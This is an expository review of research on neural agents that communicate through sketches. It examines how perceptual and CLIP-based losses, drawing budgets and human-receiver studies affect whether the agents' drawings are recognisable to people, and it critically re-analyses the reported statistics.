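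The canvas size and stroke width matched those of the human drawings, which makes this a fairer comparison than seconds against strokes. It is still inexact because the starting shapes were different and the models had tools for drawing perfect circles and rectangles. The task also rewards originality, so a model could do well by drawing something nobody has seen before. The raters judged only how recognisable an object or scene was, without naming it or seeing the drawing's title, so two raters could both give a drawing full marks while seeing different things in it.

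In *SketchFlow* (August 2026), participants compare sketches and choose the one that best matches a text prompt. This can show which method draws a better cat, but not whether anyone would recognize the drawing as a cat without the prompt.

### Programs in place of people

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a program to judge the drawings. A common method is to measure the distance between pictures as represented by a pretrained vision network. In a supplement to their Pictionary study, Khan and Sarvadevabhatla use CLIP to compare DrawBot's finished sketches with human ones, and infer that DrawBot's are reasonably interpretable to people. The text gives DrawBot's distance as 2.8, but the table lists it as 6.9, probably because the column headings are wrong. The inference would be weak with either number, because the distance measures how similar two collections of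 sketches are overall, and human guessers failed in almost half of their games with DrawBot.

Kim (2026) is more cautious about such distances in *Drawing with Strangers*. Agents trained in larger groups produced sketches that were measurably closer to pictures optimised for likeness, but Kim describes even the largest groups' sketches as "highly abstract to the human eye". A smaller distance may mean that sketches are becoming more readable, but it doesn't show that anyone can read them.

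Another approach is to have a classifier label the sketch. Mihai and Hare used CLIP to assign each sketch to one of the ten classes in their photographs. A classifier used this way always picks a class, even if a person would say that the sketch looks like nothing. It is also a poor test of sketches from a model that it helped to train. Mihai and Hare point out this bias, and CLIP recognised the class of such sketches more often than people did. Training adjusts the lines to suit the classifier, including any peculiarities that human vision doesn't share, so a good score from the same classifier partly measures how well the training worked.

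Using a different network removes that circularity, but networks still differ from people. Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 vision models on their human sketches. Sparse sketches were harder for the models, as they were for people, but even the best model was much less consistent with people than one group of people was with another. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may do better. *SEA* (2026) combines several newer kinds of model in one score. A language model lists the parts an object should have, a vision-language model checks which of them are in the sketch, and a classifier estimates the probability of the correct label. The result is more detailed than a single label, but each step still uses a program in place of a human viewer.

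Agreement with human ratings doesn't prove that a program recognises the same thing people do. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), models rated the creativity of human sketches much as people did, and the agreement fell only modestly when the models misidentified the object. Agreement was strongest for sketches that people couldn't clearly categorise, though there were relatively few of these.

A judge that works for human drawings may fail on machine drawings. AuDrA, a creativity scorer trained on human drawings, had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings of such drawings. When Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender applied it to their machine drawings, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the number of inked pixels, so it was largely measuring how much the machine had drawn. They then fitted their own scorer to people's ratings of the machine drawings. Its predictions had a correlation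 of 0.83 with the ratings for models not used in the fitting, although they still had a correlation of 0.70 with the amount of ink. This scorer predicts creativity, but the same procedure could produce a judge of recognisability if enough people first said what they saw in drawings by several senders.

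## Interpretability weights: training a sender to draw what people recognise

A program that scores finished drawings can also help to train the sender. If the score changes smoothly with the pixels, researchers can add it to the loss, and training then pushes the drawings towards a better score as well as towards success in the game. In *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare did this with the perceptual loss:

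total loss = game loss + λ × perceptual loss

The number λ is the interpretability weight. At 0, any code that the receiver can follow is as good as any other. At a very high value, the sender would copy the photograph as well as it could with 20 lines, even if the receiver couldn't use the copy. Mihai and Hare add the two losses, so their λ is 1. The perceptual loss doesn't depend on the receiver's own weights, so it trains only the sender, and the receiver has to adapt to the resulting drawings.

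### From two pictures to one number

The perceptual loss compares the sketch with the sender's photograph inside VGG16, the frozen vision network that both agents already use. VGG16 processes a picture in five blocks of layers, each of which produces a grid. Every position in the grid has a list of numbers, called features, that indicate how strongly various patterns appear there. For a photograph 96 pixels wide, the first block's grid has 96 × 96 positions with 64 features each, and the fifth block's has 6 × 6 positions with 512 features each.

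The calculation has five steps:

1. Pass the sketch and the photograph through VGG16 and record the features at the end of each block.
2. At each position, scale the list of features so that their squares add up to 1.
3. Subtract the photograph's features from the sketch's, square the differences and add them up.
4. Average the result over all positions in the grid.
5. Multiply each block's average by a weight for that block, and add the five products.

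As a formula, with the sum running over the five blocks:

perceptual loss = Σ wₗ × average over positions of ‖Ŝₗ − P̂ₗ‖²

Here wₗ is the weight of block l, Ŝₗ and P̂ₗ are the scaled features of the sketch and the photograph at one position, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of their squared differences.

Suppose a block had only two features, and at one position their values were 3 and 4 for the photograph and 0 and 2 for the sketch. Scaling turns these into 0.6 and 0.8 for the photograph and 0 and 1 for the sketch. The squared differences are 0.36 and 0.04, so this position contributes 0.40. A sketch with values of 6 and 8 would contribute 0, because scaling keeps only the proportions between features, not their overall strength. A strong black line can therefore match a faint edge in the photograph.

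VGG16's features at these layers are never negative, so each position contributes between 0 and 2. With all five blocks at a weight of 1, the perceptual loss can't exceed 10. The game loss, as Mihai and Hare write it, is 99 when the receiver gives all 100 photographs the same score, and 0 when the target leads every distractor by at least 1. With a λ of 1, the game loss therefore dominates at first, and the perceptual loss matters more once the agents play well. The same λ also gives the perceptual loss more weight in a game with ten candidates, where equal scores give a game loss of only 9, so values of λ from different experiments are hard to compare.

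Mihai and Hare adapted the loss from Richard Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that differences between such features predict well how similar two pictures look to people. Mihai and Hare also cite brain-imaging research in which sketches and photographs of the same scene produced similar activity in parts of the visual cortex. Neither finding guarantees that a smaller distance makes a drawing easier to read, since many different drawings are equally far from a photograph by this measure.

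Zhang and colleagues learned a separate weight for every feature. Mihai and Hare weight all the features within a block equally, because a network that learned the weights could reduce the loss by setting them all to zero.

### Which layers make a drawing recognisable

To find out which blocks matter, Mihai and Hare trained agents with one block's weight set to 1 and the others set to 0. The table shows the agents' average communication rates over ten training runs, and the width of the patch of the picture that can affect a single position in the grid. This width follows from VGG16's design.

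| Block | Width of patch | Original game (100 photographs) | OO-game different (10 photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 pixels | 68.4% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 14 pixels | 69.6% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 40 pixels | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| 4 | 92 pixels | 76.4% | 82.5% |
| 5 | the whole picture | 60.5% | 81.4% |

The drawings were unrecognisable with block 1 or block 2 alone, and blocks 3 to 5 gave them increasing structure. This is the researchers' own judgement, since nobody tested these drawings on other people. The width of the patches may explain this pattern. A five-pixel-wide patch of an aeroplane photograph contains little more than shading and bits of edge, so a sender can reduce the difference there without arranging its lines into an aeroplane. Features that depend on most of the picture can capture how the lines fit together.

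The agents communicated about equally well with recognisable and unrecognisable drawings, with one exception. In the original game, using block 5 for the perceptual loss lowered their success rate by about 11 percentage points from the 71.8% they reached with the game loss alone. With block 4, which also gave the drawings structure, they reached 76.4%. That is higher than the rate without any perceptual loss, although the best of five results is partly luck. How much readability reduces success therefore depends on the block at which researchers measure the resemblance, as well as on λ.

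Block 5 may do harm because VGG16 learned to name objects, and its last features reflect the kind of object more than the particular photograph. A sender trained to match them may draw a typical boat when the receiver has to pick out one specific boat. That would explain why block 5 did little harm in OO-game different, where every candidate belongs to a different class, so the receiver needs only the class.

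In another experiment, Mihai and Hare used only the first four blocks, and the communication rate in the original game fell from 69.6% to 19.1%. With only the first three, the agents didn't learn to communicate and scored 1%, the guessing rate. These results don't necessarily contradict the 71.1% for block 3 alone in the table, because Mihai and Hare made this change in both agents, which apparently also shortened the vision network through which the agents see the pictures. If so, the drop shows how much the agents need VGG16's later features to play, and is little evidence about the perceptual loss. Adding more layers from within blocks 3, 4 and 5 changed neither the communication rate nor the look of the drawings.

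### Shape instead of texture

A line drawing has almost no texture, but networks trained on ImageNet photographs rely heavily on it. A network may identify an elephant by its skin more than its outline, whereas people rely mostly on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had already addressed this with Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset in which each photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer indicates the class, so a network has to learn from shape.

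Mihai and Hare replaced the standard VGG16 with a shape-biased version trained on these repainted pictures. On photographs of objects from 101 categories, the agents' communication rate hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 78.5%, but the drawings followed the objects' outlines more closely. The drawings differed more when the photographs were of celebrities. With the standard network, they all had a similar structure, with slight variations that seemed to reflect the angle of the head. With the shape-biased network, they also showed hairstyles, hats and glasses. The agents succeeded in 98.9% of these games with the standard network and 99.6% with the shape-biased one.

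This may be an easy improvement. The researchers found the drawings considerably more interpretable, but they tested only the standard network with people, so it is unclear how many more faces, if any, people could pick out.

The resemblance also depends on the sender getting the kind of photograph it trained on. When Mihai and Hare gave the face-trained agents photographs of animals and vehicles, the sketches still looked like faces. The agents nevertheless succeeded in 15.8% of games with the standard network and 30% with the shape-biased one, far above the 1% expected from guessing. A person who trusted these drawings would be misled, because they couldn't tell from a face-like drawing of a lorry that the sender hadn't trained on that kind of photograph.

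Agents trained on the ten classes of animals and vehicles also did poorly with photographs from the 101 categories, but those trained with the perceptual loss did slightly better than those trained without it (26.7% versus 22.2%). Tying the drawings to the photographs may have made the drawings a little more useful for unfamiliar objects.

### How much success the agents lost

Mihai and Hare say that the perceptual loss makes the drawings more interpretable "at almost no cost" in communication. Their main results support this, with a qualification. The ± figures are standard deviations across ten training runs.

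| Game | Candidates | Game loss only | With perceptual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 71.8% (±6.1) | 69.6% (±2.6) |
| OO-game same | 10 | 95.5% (±0.6) | 96.0% (±0.5) |
| OO-game different | 10 | 82.7% (±0.8) | 81.1% (±0.6) |

In the original game, the rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.1, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about six points. In OO-game different, the rate fell by only 1.6 points, but that drop is about five times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. In OO-game same, the rate rose slightly.

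Mihai's doctoral thesis, *Emergent Visual Communication* (2022), gives a second pair of figures for the original game with the same kind of vision network: 75.7% with the game loss alone and 72.1% with the perceptual loss. The thesis gives no spread for these rates. The 3.6-point drop is smaller than the typical variation between training runs in the table above, so it doesn't narrow the estimate much.

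The perceptual loss reduces the agents' success so little because a drawing that resembles the photograph also helps the receiver to find it, so the two terms often push the sender in the same direction. When they conflict, success can fall much further, as the dog experiment shows. With λ at 1, the agents found the right face in only 69.2% of games when every sketch had to resemble the dog, compared with 99.6% when it had to resemble the face. Reducing λ to 0.01 raised the success rate with dog drawings to 98.9%. Mihai and Hare report no similar comparison of λ values for the ordinary perceptual loss, so they show that a weight of 1 works, but not whether a higher one would make the drawings clearer or at what point the agents would start to fail.

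### Six people in the receiver's place

The pilot study with human receivers covered three kinds of 20-line sketch and two kinds with more lines. The table compares the six people who played without feedback with the six who received it. "Right class" counts any photograph of the right kind of object, even if it was not the target.

| Sender's game and training | Machine receiver | People, no feedback | Right class, no feedback | People, feedback | Right class, feedback |
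|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, game loss only | 100% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 20.0% |
| Original, with perceptual loss | 93.3% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 37.8% | 54.4% |
| OO-game different, with perceptual loss | 83.3% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

When the agents were trained with the game loss alone, the machine receiver never failed, and people did no better than chance (10%). Adding the perceptual loss raised people's success rate by 30 percentage points, but they still scored 55 points below the machine receiver. That gap is many times larger than any drop in the agents' own success rate from drawing more clearly.

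The standard error of the 38.3% figure must lie between about 3.6 and nearly 9 points. It would be about 3.6 if the 180 human games in each setting were independent, but all six people saw the same 30 sketches, and a clear drawing is likely to be clear to everyone. If the six always agreed, we would learn no more about the sender from their 180 games than from 30, and the standard error would be nearly 9. The six people's scores had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, compared with the 9 or so expected if each had played 30 independent games, so they may well have succeeded and failed on the same sketches. Their scores varied more in other settings.

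Even on the pessimistic calculation, the 30-point improvement is about three times its standard error. Mihai and Hare also found it significant in both groups in their own tests. The exact human rate is much less certain. On the pessimistic calculation, a rate of 20% or 55% for this sender is compatible with the data.

The machine receiver's success rates are less precise than they look. Each matches a whole number of successes in 30 games, so 100% is 30 and 93.3% is 28, and the apparent drop of seven points is a difference of two games. If the perceptual loss made no difference and the agents failed in two of the 60 games, both failures would occur in the games with the perceptual loss about a quarter of the time. The averages over ten training runs in the previous table are a much better guide to how much the perceptual loss lowers the success rate.

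People found the right class in only 23.9% of games in OO-game different, compared with 55.6% in the original game. This is surprising, because Mihai and Hare judged that OO-game different made the drawings more recognisable as a type of object, because the sender can't rely on the details of one photograph. Part of the difference is luck, since some distractors in the original game belong to the target's class. A random choice there hits the right class about 19% of the time, compared with 10% in OO-game different. If people guessed whenever they recognised nothing, they recognised about 45% of the sketches from the original game and 15% of those from OO-game different.

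People in the original game could also match the layout of the lines to the exact photograph the sender saw, which is impossible when the target shows a different boat. But if many people had done so, they should have been better at picking the right photograph within the class. With 30 sketches from one sender in each setting, the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to distrust judgements of readability by the researchers who trained the agents, because they already know what each sketch is supposed to show.

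Feedback made no difference to how well people did with sketches from the original game with the perceptual loss. In OO-game different, the rate was 8.3 points higher with feedback, but the difference isn't statistically significant. A drawing that stands for a whole class might still be easier to learn than one that depends on the details of a photograph, because the same symbol comes up again. People given feedback on the game-loss sketches worked hard to reach 13.9%, with most spending 1 to 2.5 minutes on each sketch.

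The human study used one trained sender per setting, but Mihai and Hare also trained ten senders separately with the shape-biased network and overlaid their drawings. The senders drew the same main features of each photograph and differed in the finer details. By the six-codes argument, arbitrary symbols would agree much less. This agreement makes the result from a single sender more believable, although the overlays used different photographs and a different vision network from the human study.

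Even with the perceptual loss, Mihai and Hare found that the sketches of animals and birds were hard to distinguish. Twenty straight lines suit an aeroplane better than a cat, and the loss does not extend the range of drawings that the sender can make.

### Replacing the vision network with CLIP

If readable drawings depend on the features used for comparison, a better vision network should give better drawings. In October 2021, Mihai and Hare replaced VGG16 with the image half of CLIP. Both agents used it with fixed weights. ImageNet's labels only name the object in a picture, but CLIP learned from captions, which can also mention what the object is doing or where it is.

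They tested two added losses. One was the perceptual loss as before, now calculated from the features after each of CLIP's blocks, with equal weights. The other came from CLIPDraw, a drawing program by Kevin Frans and colleagues. It ignores the intermediate features and compares only the network's final summary of each picture, a single list of numbers f:

CLIPDraw loss = − Σ cos( f(t(S)), f(P) )

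S is the sketch, P is the photograph, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions. The sum runs over four random distortions t, each of which tilts the sketch in perspective, resizes it and crops it.

Mihai and Hare report that without the distortions, the loss doesn't produce sketches that resemble the photograph. Presumably a sender can find an arrangement of lines that gives the right summary but doesn't look like anything. Such an arrangement probably depends on the exact position of every line, so a tilt or a crop spoils it, whereas a recognisable horse is still recognisable when tilted. The distortions therefore favour drawings that work for the reasons people would expect, although they don't rule out others.

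The next table shows the follow-up's human results beside the earlier ones. The machine receiver chose from 100 photographs, while people chose from ten. The last column gives the results when CLIP classified the sketch itself.

| Vision network | Added loss | Machine receiver | People, right photograph | People, right class | CLIP, right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | none | 75.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
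| VGG16 | perceptual | 72.1% | 38.3% | 55.6% | 24.0% |
| VGG16 | CLIPDraw | 51.8% | 34.0% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| CLIP | none | 69.8% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| CLIP | perceptual | 63.4% | 45.3% | 63.3% | 96.4% |
| CLIP | CLIPDraw | 61.1% | 62.7% | 83.3% | 96.6% |

The better network alone didn't make the drawings readable. With only the game loss, people picked the right photograph in 5.6% of games, which is below the guessing rate. Adding the CLIPDraw loss raised this to 62.7%, the best result in the study.

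Making the drawings readable lowered the agents' success rates more here than in the earlier experiments. For the agents with CLIP, the rate fell by 6.4 points with the perceptual loss and 8.7 with the CLIPDraw loss. The largest drop, 23.9 points, came from combining VGG16 with the CLIPDraw loss, and people could read those drawings only about half as often as the best ones. Larger drops did not consistently bring clearer drawings, so it makes little sense to speak of a single exchange rate between the two. The agents' rates have no published spread, and the smaller differences may come from variation between training runs.

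The human rates need the same caution as before. Mihai and Hare say that six people took part, which would make 180 games. The percentages for the three new combinations with an added loss don't match any whole number of successes in 180 games, but they all do in 150, so these results probably come from five people. With the perceptual loss, the improvement from VGG16's 38.3% to CLIP's 45.3% is well within the margin of error. The improvement from 45.3% to 62.7% is about three standard errors if all games are independent, and less than one and a half if only the 30 sketches count as independent.

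As well as a different network, the CLIP version used larger photographs, a higher learning rate and a larger decoder to produce the lines. Mihai and Hare also tried the larger photographs and the larger decoder with VGG16, and found that they made little difference to the drawings. The network itself is therefore the most likely explanation for the difference between the CLIP and VGG16 drawings.

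The drawings may also be readable because the perceptual loss brings human categories into them. The game itself needs no labels, but people labelled the photographs that trained VGG16 and wrote the captions that trained CLIP. To test this explanation, Mihai and Hare suggest repeating the experiment with a network that learned from pictures without any labels. If the drawings were equally readable, human categories would not be necessary for readability.

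### When the same network trains and judges

Mihai and Hare used CLIP to classify the sketches from all 8,000 test games. They gave it 20 captions, "a drawing of a" and "a photo of a" followed by each of the ten class names, and assigned each sketch the class in the caption whose features were closest to the sketch's.

CLIP assigned the right class to about 96% of the sketches by senders trained with CLIP and an added loss. People chose the right class for 63.3% of the perceptual-loss sketches and 83.3% of the CLIPDraw ones. CLIP chose among ten names, while people chose among ten photographs. Random guessing would give the right class 19% of the time for people and 10% for CLIP, so the difference in guessing rates doesn't explain why CLIP scored higher.

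CLIP gave the right class to 96.4% of the sketches and 97.3% of the photographs. Both added losses push a sketch's features towards those of its photograph. Once the two are close enough, the class name nearest to the photograph is also the nearest to the sketch, whatever the sketch looks like to people. The sketches' high score therefore mainly shows that training brought their features close to those of the photographs.

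The features only have to be close enough for the classes to match. They still differ, since CLIP placed at least 96% of these sketches nearer to "a drawing of" than to "a photo of".

The VGG16 rows give an idea of how an independent classifier would score the sketches, because CLIP had no part in training those senders. With the perceptual loss, CLIP assigned the right class to 24.0% of the VGG16 sketches, while people chose the right class 55.6% of the time. CLIP's accuracy was therefore 32 points lower than people's on these sketches, but 33 points higher on the sketches it had helped to train. Replacing VGG16 with CLIP quadrupled the share of sketches that CLIP classified correctly and raised the share that people classified correctly by about eight points.

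CLIP also ranked the two VGG16 senders differently from people. It gave the CLIPDraw version 41.2% and the perceptual version 24.0%, while people did slightly better with the perceptual version. The difference in people's results is too small to show which version is clearer, but it doesn't support the large gap in CLIP's scores.

An independent judge would therefore be fairer for comparing training methods, but it could still predict poorly how many people understand a drawing, as CLIP did for the VGG16 sketches. Researchers could score all six senders with a third network, trained on other data, and ask people to name a sample of the sketches from each. If the network and the people ranked the senders in the same order, the network could reasonably replace people in later comparisons.

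### Losses that learn from human judgements

VGG16 and CLIP learned to match pictures with words, and their agreement with people about what looks similar is a by-product. Researchers have since trained networks directly on people's judgements of similarity. DreamSim, for example, learned partly from people's choices about which of two pictures looked more like a third. In *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a sketching agent with DreamSim because it matches human judgements better than CLIP or the distance that Zhang and colleagues developed.

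Their agent is a language model that can also process images. It receives a description of an object, a description of the next part to draw and a picture of the canvas so far. It outputs curves, each defined by eight coordinates. The researchers first train it to imitate reference sketches, then let it draw several versions of each sketch. After every part, DreamSim compares the canvas with the reference sketch at the same stage, and training makes the versions that score above the group's average more likely. The agent gets a score after drawing a horse's legs, for example, before it draws the head, whereas a sender trained with the perceptual loss gets a single score for the finished drawing.

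Because the agent learns by trial and error, the reward doesn't have to change smoothly with the pixels. Researchers could therefore reward almost anything a program can check, including answers to questions about a drawing. *StableSketcher* (2025) uses question-answering feedback to improve an image generator's sketches.

Du and colleagues also have a λ in their formula, but it has a different purpose:

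reward = DreamSim similarity + λ × stroke-count reward

The stroke-count reward is 1 if the finished drawing has as many curves as the reference, and it falls in proportion to the difference. A drawing with 25 curves would get 0.75 if the reference has 20. The researchers added this reward because their training method tends to favour longer outputs. Here λ controls brevity, and the DreamSim term keeps the drawing recognisable.

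Du and colleagues use Long-CLIP to measure automatically how well the finished sketch matches its text description. They trained the agent with a different program, DreamSim, but the two are not fully independent. DreamSim combines several networks, one of which is CLIP, and Long-CLIP is an extended version of CLIP. Long-CLIP's scores may therefore reflect some of the same peculiarities that the agent learned to satisfy. The researchers also ran user studies, and report that their agent significantly improves on earlier systems.

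A program drew the reference sketches, optimising the lines to suit an image generator. The agent can learn from DreamSim to draw sketches that resemble these references, but not clearer ones. It also has no receiver that must pick out a target, so its results can't show how much a loss based on human judgements would reduce communication success. Researchers could measure this in Mihai and Hare's game by replacing VGG16 with DreamSim in the perceptual loss, then having a larger group of people take the receiver's place.

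## Drawing budgets: what limits on strokes and pixels do

The perceptual loss influences what the sender draws. Researchers can also limit how much it draws, but a limit may not by itself make the drawings clearer to people. A person who has only a few strokes for a bicycle will probably draw two wheels and a frame and leave out the bell. A sender under a similarly tight limit might also have to stick to essentials. But for a sender trained on the game loss, the essentials are whatever helps its receiver, and a person might not notice them at all.

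### Strokes, pixels and steps

Researchers can count drawing in at least three ways.

| Budget | What it limits | What the sender can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | The number of lines or curves | Their length and position |
| Marked pixels | The amount of ink on the canvas | Where the ink goes |
| Drawing steps | The number of actions before the drawing ends | How much to draw with each action |

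A drawing with few strokes can still contain a lot of ink, since five long lines may leave more than twenty short ones. One curve can also trace an outline that would take several straight lines. *Conditional Human Sketch Synthesis with Explicit Abstraction Control* (2023) argues that the number of points in a sketch controls its abstraction more directly than the number of strokes. In a test with 100 shoes, CLIPasso's sketches matched the photographs much less well when it had fewer strokes, but fewer strokes also meant a shorter total length of line. The paper's own program did about equally well with any number of strokes and better with more points.

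A drawing budget can cap the marks a sender makes or penalize it for drawing more. Researchers have capped the number of marked pixels for agents that answer questions from a sketch. In other experiments, the reward shrinks with every drawing step, which gives the sender a reason to stop early. Some agents that use words similarly lose reward for longer messages. Mihai and Hare's sender instead outputs exactly 20 lines for every photograph and gains nothing by using fewer.

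### How much fits into five lines

The smallest quota that Mihai and Hare tried was five lines. On their canvas of 96 by 96 pixels, each coordinate has 96 possible values to the nearest pixel, so it can carry log₂ 96, or about 6.6, bits. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities.) Five lines have 20 coordinates:

20 × log₂ 96 ≈ 132 bits

Many of these combinations produce the same picture, because the finished sketch doesn't show the order in which the lines were drawn (120 possibilities) or which end of each line came first. Subtracting 6.9 bits for the order and 5 bits for the directions leaves about 120 bits.

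Giving each of the 8,000 test photographs its own number takes log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits. Five lines can hold nine times that many bits. Even one black pixel would be enough, because it could be in any of 9,216 places.

The agents could play as well as they do with less than 13 bits. Suppose a sender sorted all photographs at random into 128 equally large groups and its message gave only the group, which takes 7 bits. The receiver would rule out every candidate from the other groups and guess among the rest. With 100 candidates, its average success rate would be

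(1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰) ÷ (100/128) ≈ 0.70

That is about how often Mihai and Hare's agents succeed in the original game.

The 120 bits are an upper limit, since the receiver may miss a one-pixel shift. The sender also has to draw photographs it has never seen, so its code must depend on what they contain and can't be a simple list. But coarser drawing hardly changes the conclusion. If each coordinate had only eight possible values, far enough apart for anyone to see the difference, five lines would still carry about 48 bits.

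A limit on strokes therefore leaves ample room for a private code. It restricts recognizable drawings much more, because very few arrangements of five straight lines look like a horse, and even those may look just as much like a table.

### From five lines to fifty

Mihai and Hare found that the agents did no better when they could draw more lines, which suggests that the number of lines wasn't restricting what they could tell each other. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs.

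| Lines | Original game (100 photographs) | OO-game different (10 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.4% (±1.6) | 80.7% (±1.1) |
| 10 | 69.5% (±3.3) | 80.9% (±0.6) |
| 20 | 69.6% (±2.6) | 81.1% (±0.6) |
| 30 | 71.1% (±1.9) | not reported |
| 40 | 70.0% (±2.1) | not reported |
| 50 | 69.2% (±1.4) | not reported |

In the original game, agents that drew five lines did better than those that drew 20, by about four standard errors. From ten lines upwards there was no steady trend, although Mihai and Hare describe success as decreasing with the number of lines. The success rate rose slightly at 30 lines, then fell again, and at 50 it was almost the same as at ten. In OO-game different, the number of lines made no noticeable difference.

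The pattern is similar when the sender draws a cloud of points. The agents succeeded in 75% of games with 10 points, 71% with 50 and 66% with 100. Ten points have 20 coordinates, the same number as five lines, and the success rates for ten points and five lines are close. Mihai and Hare don't report the spread of the results for point drawings, but a fall of nine percentage points is large compared with the usual variation between their training runs.

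The drawings changed in the opposite direction. Mihai and Hare judged that ten points meant nothing to a human observer, but outlines began to emerge with 50 and especially with 100. The sender that drew 20 lines tended to cover the whole area the object occupied in the photograph. Senders with 30 or more lines varied their lengths, and the short lines helped make the object recognisable. Even five lines seemed to follow the object's overall shape in OO-game different, so a small quota doesn't remove all likeness.

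It is less clear why extra marks should lower the agents' success. The line-drawing agents apparently all trained with the perceptual loss, since the 20-line results match those in the main experiment. A sender with more marks may reduce that loss further by following outlines that don't help the receiver much. Repeating the series with the game loss alone would test this. It would also test the intuition about economy more directly, because the perceptual loss pushes the drawings towards likeness however many lines there are.

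Kim also gives every sender a fixed number of straight lines, and finds that training in larger groups helps agents that didn't train together understand each other. This holds for several different numbers of lines, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on one particular number.

### What people gained from thirty more lines

Mihai and Hare asked their human players to read both 20-line and 50-line sketches. All the senders in this comparison trained with the perceptual loss, and random guessing would succeed in 10% of games.

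| Game and group | 20 lines | 50 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no feedback | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Original, feedback | 37.8% | 42.8% |
| OO-game different, no feedback | 23.9% | 38.9% |
| OO-game different, feedback | 32.2% | 41.7% |

Mihai and Hare read these results as showing that more strokes improve communication in both games, although they note that the group without feedback did about equally well with either number in the original game. The evidence for that game is very thin. The two groups together picked the right photograph in 137 of 360 games with 20 lines and 144 with 50, a difference well within the range of chance.

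The 15-point improvement in OO-game different looks more substantial. It is about three standard errors if every game counts as independent, but only 1.3 if the real sample is the 30 sketches that all six people saw. The group with feedback also improved, by about nine points, which makes it less likely that the first group was just lucky. The improvement is plausible, but it needs a larger test because both groups saw the same 30 sketches by one sender.

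The extra lines may also have helped people tell similar photographs apart. In the original game, the share of people's guesses that had the right class fell from 55.6% with 20 lines to 47.8% with 50 when there was no feedback, and from 54.4% to 52.2% when there was. But when people chose the right class, they picked the right photograph 80% of the time with 50 lines, compared with 69% with 20. Perhaps the additional lines showed the position or outline of the particular boat. But the 50-line games may simply have had fewer distractors from the target's class, so this is only a lead for a later experiment.

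With 50 lines, the machine receiver got only two more of its 30 games right in each setting. Mihai and Hare didn't test people on five-line or ten-line sketches, where a shortage of lines should matter most.

### Sparse drawings in larger studies

Much larger studies suggest that people recognise fuller drawings more easily, although none of them involves a trained receiver. In the naming test by Mukherjee and colleagues, the share of correct labels rose by five to six percentage points each time the drawing time doubled, from four seconds up to 32. People given more time to draw also used more strokes. A further 1,481 people labelled CLIPasso's sketches, which were limited by number of strokes rather than drawing time, and they also did better when the sketches had more strokes.

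The fuller drawings also did better than the sparse ones on *SEA*'s efficiency score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rewards a sketch that a classifier recognises with confidence although it shows few of the parts people usually draw. On six kinds of object from Mukherjee and colleagues' collection, the score rose from −0.56 for the four-second sketches to 0.43 for the 32-second ones. The average share of the usual parts shown rose from 22% to 45%, but the classifier's average confidence in the right answer rose faster, from 0.17 to 0.75.

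So the extra parts helped more than they hurt, at least by this measure. The result depends partly on the formula, which penalises an unrecognisable sketch however little it shows. The averages also obscure some very good sparse drawings, since a few strokes can be enough for a simple object if they are the right ones. One four-second hat showed a quarter of the expected parts, and the classifier gave the right answer a probability of 0.99. An eight-second hat showed more parts but got only 0.14.

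Adding strokes helps only up to a point. *SketchXplain* (2026) describes a program that uses sketches to explain an image classifier's decisions, including decisions about facial expressions. The researchers tried 4, 6, 12, 24 and 36 strokes. More strokes made the sketches match the photograph and the classifier better, but the improvement levelled off after 12, while the drawings kept getting more complex. The additional strokes also made it slightly easier to infer a person's gender and ethnicity, so privacy is a good reason to stop drawing once the meaning is clear.

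### When people choose to draw less

People draw economically even without a quota. *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication* (Fan, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 192 people played a drawing game in pairs. Both players saw the same four objects. The sketcher drew one of them, with no time limit, and the viewer had to pick it out. In "far" games, the objects were a bird, a car, a chair and a dog. In "close" games, all four were of one kind, such as four different dogs.

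| | Far games | Close games |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing time | 13.7 seconds | 30.3 seconds |
| Strokes | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Canvas covered | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Viewer's success (guessing: 25%) | 99.7% | 87.9% |
| Outsiders' success (guessing: 3.1%) | 37.5% | 54.2% |

(The preprint swaps the two stroke counts in one sentence, but the surrounding text makes clear which is which.)

The outsiders were 112 other people, who saw the drawings later and had to choose among all 32 objects in the experiment. A quick outline of a dog is enough to tell it from a car and a chair, but it is much less useful for deciding which of eight dogs it shows. So the drawings that the partner identified almost perfectly were the harder ones for the outsiders.

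Fan and colleagues built a model of the sketcher's choice, in which the value of a drawing is

value = wᵢ × informativity − w꜀ × cost

Cost depends on the time the drawing takes, and the two weights set how much each part matters. Informativity is itself a mixture:

informativity = w_d × ln(chance that the viewer picks the target) + (1 − w_d) × resemblance

The weight w_d sets the balance between telling the target apart from these particular distractors and looking like it in general. If the target is a basset hound and the distractors are a bird, a car and a chair, any dog-like outline gives the viewer a chance close to 1 of picking it. The logarithm of that chance is close to 0, so adding the long ears takes time and gains almost nothing. If the distractors are three other dogs, the ears are worth drawing, because the same outline might leave the viewer with a one-in-four chance, whose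 logarithm is −1.39.

The full model explained people's choices better than a version that ignored the distractors and one that ignored cost. It ranked the version of a drawing that suited the context higher about 60% of the time, while the other two did no better than chance. The evidence for including cost is weaker than the evidence for including distractors, because when resemblance scores came from a vision network instead of people's answers, the version without cost fitted slightly better in two of the five splits of the data.

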